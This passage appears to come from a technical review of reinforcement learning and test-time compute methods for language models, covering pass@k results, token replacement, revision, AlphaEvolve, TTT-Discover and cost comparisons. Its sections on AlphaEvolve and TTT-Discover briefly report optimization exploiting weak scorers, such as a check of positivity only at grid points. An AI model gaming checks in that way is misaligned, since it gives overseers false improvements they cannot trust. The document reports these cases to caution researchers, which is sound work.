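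Their experiments fit this account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set and tested it on two harder benchmarks. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These problems provided no correct answers to reinforce, so the updates could only make the model's mistakes less likely. Training only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

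After ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved. Chen and colleagues conclude that a fall in average pass@256 does not prove that the model has learned nothing new. That is right, although some of the newly solved problems may have had success rates too low for 256 samples to detect. Their results and those of Yue and colleagues both favour stopping early, since the last part of training gained little at k = 1 and lost several points at k = 256.

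### Conditions for finding new answers

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial-scale model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether a skill is new or was learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training models from scratch. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. The grader checked every step as well as the answer, so lucky guesses did not count.

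They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not, whatever the training data. The base model sometimes solved problems of 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved longer ones. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on that range and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, by as much as 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard for the model.

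Another experiment tested whether skills carry over to an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. In pretraining, the model saw only two-operation problems in the new setting. Reinforcement learning extended its skills there when those problems made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or none of it. The models are tiny and the problems artificial, but the results could explain why studies of mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, often find no gain at large k.

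Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, examined what a model needs before GRPO starts. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another added three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence, including both kinds. Qu taught three small models the two operations separately, gave some copies 100 or 300 examples of combined sequences, and then ran GRPO. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after GRPO.

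| Combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| 300 | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

All the models in the first row could carry out each operation almost perfectly, yet two of them learned nothing from GRPO because they never combined the operations correctly and so never earned a reward. Gemma did learn, although it had solved none of the 150 test problems before training. Qu found that it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough to start from. A model with a pass@k of zero on a test set may therefore still learn the skill, and a later rise in its score does not prove that the skill was absent before training.

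Agents that use tools can also get past the base model's limits, because a search result can supply information the model lacks. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used 200 questions to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a search tool. In their hardest test questions, what to search for next depended on the result of an earlier search. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the agent must first find out who directed it. The agent had up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

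On 100 such questions, the base model did slightly better with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. This is the opposite of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, but six changes are not much evidence. If training had no effect and each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Including 100 easier search questions, where the trained model also gained five and lost one, strengthens the evidence, because a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur by chance about 4% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that training should not have affected, the model gained three and lost three.

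Imitating expert search runs on the same 200 questions reduced the number solved to 73. It also cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gains from reinforcement learning to a shift among strategies the base model already had, mostly in how the agent used what it found. So even this result, which they describe as an expansion of ability, may come from making rare answers likelier.

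### Supplying the first success

GRPO doesn't help with a problem the model never solves. It compares responses to the same prompt, so if they all fail, the reward has no effect on the update. If the model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, a group of eight responses will contain no successes 96% of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, get around this with a few worked solutions from a teacher. Each round has three stages:

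1. Draw up to 256 responses to each training problem, and record how many it takes to get a right answer.
2. Choose ten problems that take just over 32 attempts and ten that lie just beyond 256. Fine-tune the model on the teacher's solutions to these 20.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough to produce some rewards. Then measure again and start the next round.

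After three rounds, average pass@256 over five models and three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than the starting models' average. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied solutions the models had not found, so the gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k.

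The starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 20.3% on MATH500 for Qwen3-8B, but the pretrained version scored 76.0% in the test of power sampling on newer models, described earlier. Their DeepSeek model, which was already tuned for long reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 in a single attempt. The evaluation may have cut answers short or rejected their format, and some of the improvement may come from fixing those problems.

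Longer training can also improve a model that seems to have stopped improving. When Du and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy ignoring format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The gain in this single-attempt score shows better reasoning, but not whether the base model could have reached the same answers with more samples.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

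Zhang and colleagues, who ran that test of power sampling, also asked which of a trained model's token choices produce its gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), they tested Qwen3-4B-Base together with a GRPO-trained version of it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Both models read the same text at every step. When their most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

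The two models differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions raised the other model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so the substitution recovered about 90% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

The first word had a surprisingly large effect. Every response began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, and making the base model start with that word was enough to raise its score to 13.2%. When the base model also wrote its own most likely token wherever the two models differed, the score was 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain came from the trained model's tokens.

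Simple rules did not reproduce the gain. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position lowered its score to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that, in successful responses to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only a small share.

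A larger run, with 256 or 512 samples per problem, measured how the three methods compare as k grows.

| k | Base model | Trained model | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At k = 256, the trained model had lost its lead over the base model, while token replacement solved more problems than either. It led the trained model by 6.1 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (−0.3 to 10.7), though the lead over the base model could be due to chance because its interval includes zero. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, reached only 61.5%. The pattern was similar for an 8-billion-parameter pair, with token replacement at 72.5%, the trained model at 66.8% and the base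 model at 68.3%.

The experiment shows that a model can keep most of the accuracy gained in training without losing as much variety. As with the earlier methods that borrow tokens from a stronger model, it does not measure what the base model could have written alone. The method may also move far from the base model, even though only 4% of the tokens are borrowed. The responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed ones. If the base model gave each of those a probability of 0.3, they would add up to about 300 nats of KL divergence. Restricting the base model to its right answers on a problem it solves 10% of the time takes only 2.3 nats. Much of the 300 would reflect differences in wording that have little to do with being right.

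Some of the lead at k = 256 may also come from guessing, since token replacement gave more varied final answers than the trained model. The comparison is by number of attempts and doesn't account for the computation each attempt takes. Token replacement runs two models at every step, and its responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

### Revising with feedback

Most of the methods above either sample from one fixed distribution or train the model across many problems. Another approach works on a single problem in rounds, using the best result so far to change what the model is likely to write next.

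A model that builds on its best-scoring attempts can reach answers that would practically never appear in one draw. Suppose a good program needs ten improvements in sequence, and an attempt has a 1% chance of making the next one. The chance of making all ten in a single attempt is one in 10^20. If a scorer detects each improvement and the model builds on it, each improvement takes 100 attempts on average and the whole program takes about 1,000.

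The simplest version is revision with feedback:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A scorer checks it and returns details, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The model receives the problem, the draft and the feedback, and writes a new version.
4. The process repeats until a version passes or the budget runs out, and returns the best version by score.

The feedback has to contain information that the model did not already have. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to GSM8K problems with no outside check. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. When the program used reference answers to decide which of the model's answers to leave alone, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

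*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) shows how the quality of the tests affects accuracy. The model wrote its own unit tests, ran its program against them, and wrote a short note on what had gone wrong before trying again. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and the method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%.

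Current models revise much better than these older ones, but a revision method still needs comparing with independent samples that use the same amount of compute. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison and found that the gains were often modest. The quality of the error explanations limited the repairs. GPT-4 repaired 33% of faulty programs with its own explanations and 53% with those of human programmers.

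### Evolutionary search over programs

Revision follows one draft, and a bad early choice can trap it. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs instead. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system that works as follows:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
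2. The system picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt with other strong programs and their scores.
3. Gemini models propose changes to the code.
4. The system runs each new program, scores it and adds it to the database.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, often for thousands of programs.

The database keeps good programs of different kinds so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. As the search goes on, the prompt contains better programs, but the network's weights never change.

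AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. On a collection of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a rule for scheduling jobs that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A version that always started from the original program instead of from later ones did worse on both problems tested, which suggests that building on earlier results was important.

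All these tasks have an automatic scorer that is hard to exploit. For example, it can check whether a proposed way to multiply matrices gives the right product. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), however, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and saw it exploit weak checks, such as one that tested whether a function was positive only at a grid of points. A false improvement is especially damaging in this kind of search because it enters the database with a high score, and the search copies it into later programs.

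### Training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which changes the network's weights as well as the prompt. It trains the model on the one problem the user wants to solve, and it needs only one excellent answer, even if the average answer stays poor.

Each of its 50 training steps has three parts:

1. Choose several earlier solutions to build on. The choice favours solutions that have led to the highest score so far, with a bonus for those that the system has tried less often.
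2. Generate 512 new attempts from these starting points, run them and score them.
3. Update the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable, then add the new solutions to the store.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which would favour safe, slightly better solutions. TTT-Discover instead maximises the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β). This equals the exact value from the section on steering, divided by β. The method adjusts β as it goes, so that each update strongly favours the best attempts without moving the model too far.

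The experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and cost a few hundred dollars per problem. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the method lowered the best known upper bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a GPU program that, on one type of chip, ran in about half the time of the best human entry. It did not beat AlphaEvolve on every problem. Drawing 25,600 attempts from the unchanged model, the same number the method used, gave worse results.

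The method needs a graded score, because if every attempt on a hard problem simply fails, training has nothing to reinforce, as with GRPO. The score also has to stay accurate under heavy optimization. A scoring error that one attempt in 1,000 triggers will turn up about 26 times in 25,600 attempts even if nothing favours it, and training makes it more common as soon as it scores well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a similar danger for systems that generate their own tasks and rewards, where the model and its scorer can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stalls or declines. Before accepting a record from such a search, a team should check the winning solution with a held-out scorer.

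## Choosing a method for a given budget and level of access

Someone who uses a model through a commercial service can't run many of these methods. Guided decoding and power sampling need token probabilities, and training needs the weights or a fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra always uses reasoning. Majority voting, best-of-n, revision and evolutionary search still work because they need only complete responses. Soft best-of-n and the chi-squared method also work, but they need scores as well.

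The choice also depends on when the scorer is available. A team may have reference answers for old problems but none for new queries, or experts who can grade a training set but not live traffic. Training can use those scores directly, while best-of-n needs a score for every candidate response to a new query. A reward model trained on the experts' grades can supply these scores, but it adds its own errors.

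The table compares what the main methods need. Delay is relative to generating a single response and assumes hardware that can generate several in parallel. The figures for guidance and power sampling come from tests described earlier.

| Method | Access | Scorer calls | Tokens per query | Delay | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Samples | None | n responses | Longest response | None |
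| Best-of-n | Samples | n per query | n responses | Longest response, plus scoring | None |
| Revision | Samples | One per draft | All drafts and critiques | All drafts and critiques in turn | None |
| Blockwise best-of-K | Continuations of partial text | K per block | K responses | One response, plus scoring each block | Usually a prefix scorer |
| Token-level guidance | Token probabilities | Every token | One response | 2.5 to 16 times | Usually a prefix scorer |
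| Power sampling, accept-or-reject | Token probabilities | None | About 9 responses | 28 times | None |
| Power sampling, sequential Monte Carlo | Token probabilities | None | 64 responses | 1.6 times | None |
| Fine-tuning on scored outputs | Weights | Training only | One response | One response | One scored dataset, one run |
| Offline value learning | Weights | Only to build the dataset | One response, two networks | Slightly longer | Value network on a fixed dataset |
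| Online reinforcement learning | Weights | Training only | One response | One response | Repeated generation, scoring and updates |

### When training pays for itself

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to imitate best-of-16 and generates 16 responses to each of 100,000 training prompts, or 1.6 million responses. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so training once on the best response to each prompt takes as much computation as generating another 300,000 responses. If scoring takes as much as generating 100,000 more, the total computation is equivalent to generating two million responses.

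Best-of-16 needs 15 extra responses per query. Fine-tuning therefore pays for itself after 2,000,000/15, or about 133,000 queries, provided that it reaches the same quality. If F is the cost of training and s the cost of scoring a response, both measured in generated responses, the general formula is

break-even queries = F / (n − 1 + n·s)

In this example s is 1/16, so scoring 16 candidates takes as much compute as generating one more response, and the break-even point falls to 125,000 queries. But if the trained model only matches best-of-4, it saves the compute of 3.25 responses per query, and the break-even point rises to about 615,000. At 1,000 queries a day, a team needs about four months to reach even 125,000, and it has to start again if it switches to a new base model in that time.

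### When the model can't represent the target

Whether fine-tuning can match best-of-n depends partly on what the network can represent. The theory paper *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025; AISTATS 2026) compares the two methods on a simple problem in which each prompt has one correct response, a string of T bits. Fine-tuning trains a next-token predictor on m correct strings. Best-of-n trains a reward model on m strings from the base model, each labelled right or wrong, and uses it to choose among new samples.

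When the predictor can represent the target exactly and the training strings are perfect, the error of fine-tuning shrinks roughly as log(T)/m, where T is the response length in tokens and m is the number of training examples. If the label depends only on the last token, the error of best-of-n can shrink as slowly as T/m, ignoring logarithms of m. For a 1,000-token response, log T is about 7, so fine-tuning can have a much smaller error. This is because fine-tuning trains on every token of a correct response, while the reward model's labels indicate only whether the last token was right. If the label depends on the whole string, response length has little effect on either method's error.

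When no available predictor matches the target exactly, fine-tuning can fail completely. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case where fine-tuning selects a predictor that always gets the last token wrong, even though another available predictor would always get it right. The training loss counts every token equally, although only the last one matters. The predictor also always continues from correct text during training, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

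Best-of-n can still work in this situation. Let α be the lowest probability that the base model gives a correct response to any prompt, and κ the error rate of the best available reward model. The chance that n samples contain no correct response is at most (1 − α)^n, and the chance that the reward model misjudges any of them is at most nκ. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the sum of these bounds is lowest at about 22 samples, where best-of-n gives a correct answer at least 68% of the time. Reducing κ to 0.001 raises this minimum to 95%, with 44 samples.

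In a third case, the predictor can represent the target, but the training strings differ from it. Both methods eventually succeed, but fine-tuning can need a number of examples proportional to T, while best-of-n does not. The paper offers this as a partial explanation for why best-of-n overtook fine-tuning as the training set grew in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K.

The failures of fine-tuning are worst-case results, and the theory assumes that the training data comes from an outside source of good answers rather than from the base model's own best samples. In practice, fine-tuning is preferable when the network is expressive enough for the task, especially if responses are long, and best-of-n is preferable when it isn't but the base model already produces good answers fairly often.

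### Comparisons at equal compute

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using versions of Google's PaLM 2 trained to revise answers or score steps. On MATH problems, beam search guided by step scores beat best-of-n at small budgets but often fell behind at larger ones, up to 256 samples. Extra search helped on harder questions but made results worse on easy ones, apparently because it exploited errors in the scorer. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions.

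Choosing a strategy by each question's difficulty roughly matched or beat best-of-n with as few as a quarter of the samples. But the researchers estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and didn't count those samples in the comparison.

They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered once. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can spend

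M + 3(M − 1) × (pretraining tokens / tokens generated in use)

times its usual computation on each answer before the totals match. With M = 14, this is about 258 times when the model generates 0.16 tokens in use for every pretraining token, but only 16 times when it generates 22. The small model generally did better on easier questions or with light use, and the large one on hard questions or with heavy use. Someone choosing between two finished models doesn't pay for pretraining, so only the difference in running costs matters.

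Before pretraining a model, a developer can also plan for repeated sampling. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises the pretraining and sampling budgets together and favours overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than would be best if only the pretraining budget mattered.

Later studies disagree about whether to draw more responses or let one response run longer. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared the two at equal token counts. On GSM8K, one long answer from Falcon3-7B was right 81.5% of the time, while several copies that exchanged messages reached 91.4%. Voting among copies that exchanged no messages did about as well. However, these small models stopped benefiting from longer reasoning after a few hundred tokens.

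In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that refining answers in sequence beat parallel generation at every budget, scoring about 0.49 against 0.45 at 160,000 tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 models on long tasks where each turn builds on the last. Voting with as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly, and did worse than either reasoning or a larger model. Longer reasoning probably helps most when each step depends on the one before and the model has been trained to use the extra length.

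The best response length varies even among reasoning models. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its longer responses and 22% of its shorter ones, while DeepSeek-R1 was right in 48% of its longer responses and 61% of its shorter ones. A rule such as voting among the shortest responses can therefore help one model and hurt another. They also found that adding beams to beam search did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Their version of beam search kept the most likely partial responses and used no reward model.

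Parallel sampling has an advantage when delay matters more than token use. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning used fewer tokens on MATH-500, but that voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. It may be possible to stop even sooner, because in *Parallel-Probe* (2026) the eventual winning answer first took the lead, on average, 31% of the way through the longest response.

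The budget also has to cover the scorer. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) had a language model write 32 judgments of each solution that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated. Judging needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to reach the same accuracy on MATH, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) used a judge more sparingly, drawing two answers and generating more only if the judge rejected both. With Qwen3-32B, this reached 77% on AIME 2025 with three quarters as many tokens as voting. Judges are most useful where voting fails. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model that read all the attempts before answering made most of its corrections on questions where fewer than half the attempts were right.

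### Comparing methods by price

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured costs in dollars, counting every model call, including those used for judging. They tested five low-cost models on 350 tasks and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. On 100 programming tasks, the method of choosing among answers mattered more than the number of attempts. The table shows the combined results for the five models.

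| Attempts and selection | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Two attempts, chosen by the task's public examples | 450 |
| Three attempts, chosen by the same model as judge | 376 |
| The same three, keeping the first program if the judge gives no usable choice | 437 |
| The same three, chosen by the public examples | 453 |

The judge made results worse than a single attempt, mostly because it often returned no usable choice. Running the public examples to choose a program was more accurate and 12% to 49% cheaper. At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 cases, so a better selector could have added only four correct programs. On mathematics, the judge picked 186 correct answers and voting picked 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less.

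Revision gave no clear gain. If a share p of first answers is right, and revision fixes a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)·r − p·d

If revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 5% of correct answers wrong, it improves accuracy only when the initial accuracy is below 80%. In the PaLM 2 study, the revision model turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers selected the best answer from the whole sequence of revisions instead of taking the last.

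Agents did worse still. A review after every two steps cut DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 78 to 55 on 160 tasks that involved operating apps. Drafting several plans and choosing one lowered the five models' average by more than four points, but for some models the process often failed before they carried out any plan.

Switching to a different model can work better than any of these methods. On mathematics, Opus 5.5 scored 95% at $0.103 per task, while Flash with three attempts and a judge scored 87% at $0.176, or $0.088 at off-peak prices. On programming, a single attempt by Flash scored 99% at $0.013, and no tested selection method beat it on either accuracy or price. On the app tasks, Opus solved 92.5%, while the best low-cost setup solved 51%.

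### Parallel sampling in current products

The leading laboratories now sell extra attempts as a setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* page warns that some requests take several minutes. A typical request in GPT-6 Astra's pro mode costs several times more, according to the reseller OpenRouter's page *GPT-6 Astra Pro*.

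Google's version, Deep Think, generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before answering, according to *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*. Best-of-n can't combine ideas this way. Google also used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to use this longer reasoning.

A team considering such a mode can compare it with running best-of-n itself on the standard model at the same total price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch processing at half the standard price and fast mode at double, so a team that can wait for batch results gets twice as many samples for its money as it would at the standard price.

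### Checking a claimed improvement

These checks apply to a published result as well as to a team's own tests:

1. Compare methods at equal cost, counting every call for scoring, critique and failed attempts, and report delay separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page lists 84.6% for that system on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but its table has no column for computation. The two systems also belong to different model versions.
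2. Grade the results with a held-out scorer. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the false positives they found would have been invisible if the same unit tests had both selected and graded the programs.
3. Tune the baselines as carefully as the new method. They should include low temperature, majority voting where answers can match, best-of-n with a well-chosen n, and a stronger model answering once. Check for technical faults too: in the study by Yang and colleagues, supplying one missing software library raised Opus 5.5 from 93% to 99% on programming.
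4. Measure diversity as well as single-attempt accuracy. Pass@k at large k can reveal lost solutions, and for open-ended writing it helps to count how many responses are really different.
5. Report the uncertainty, and account for the number of comparisons. Flash's rise from 46 to 52 correct answers on 60 mathematics problems had a p-value of 0.031 on its own, but was not significant after correction for the study's 44 comparisons. Repeating the whole procedure, including training where there is any, shows how much the result varies between runs.
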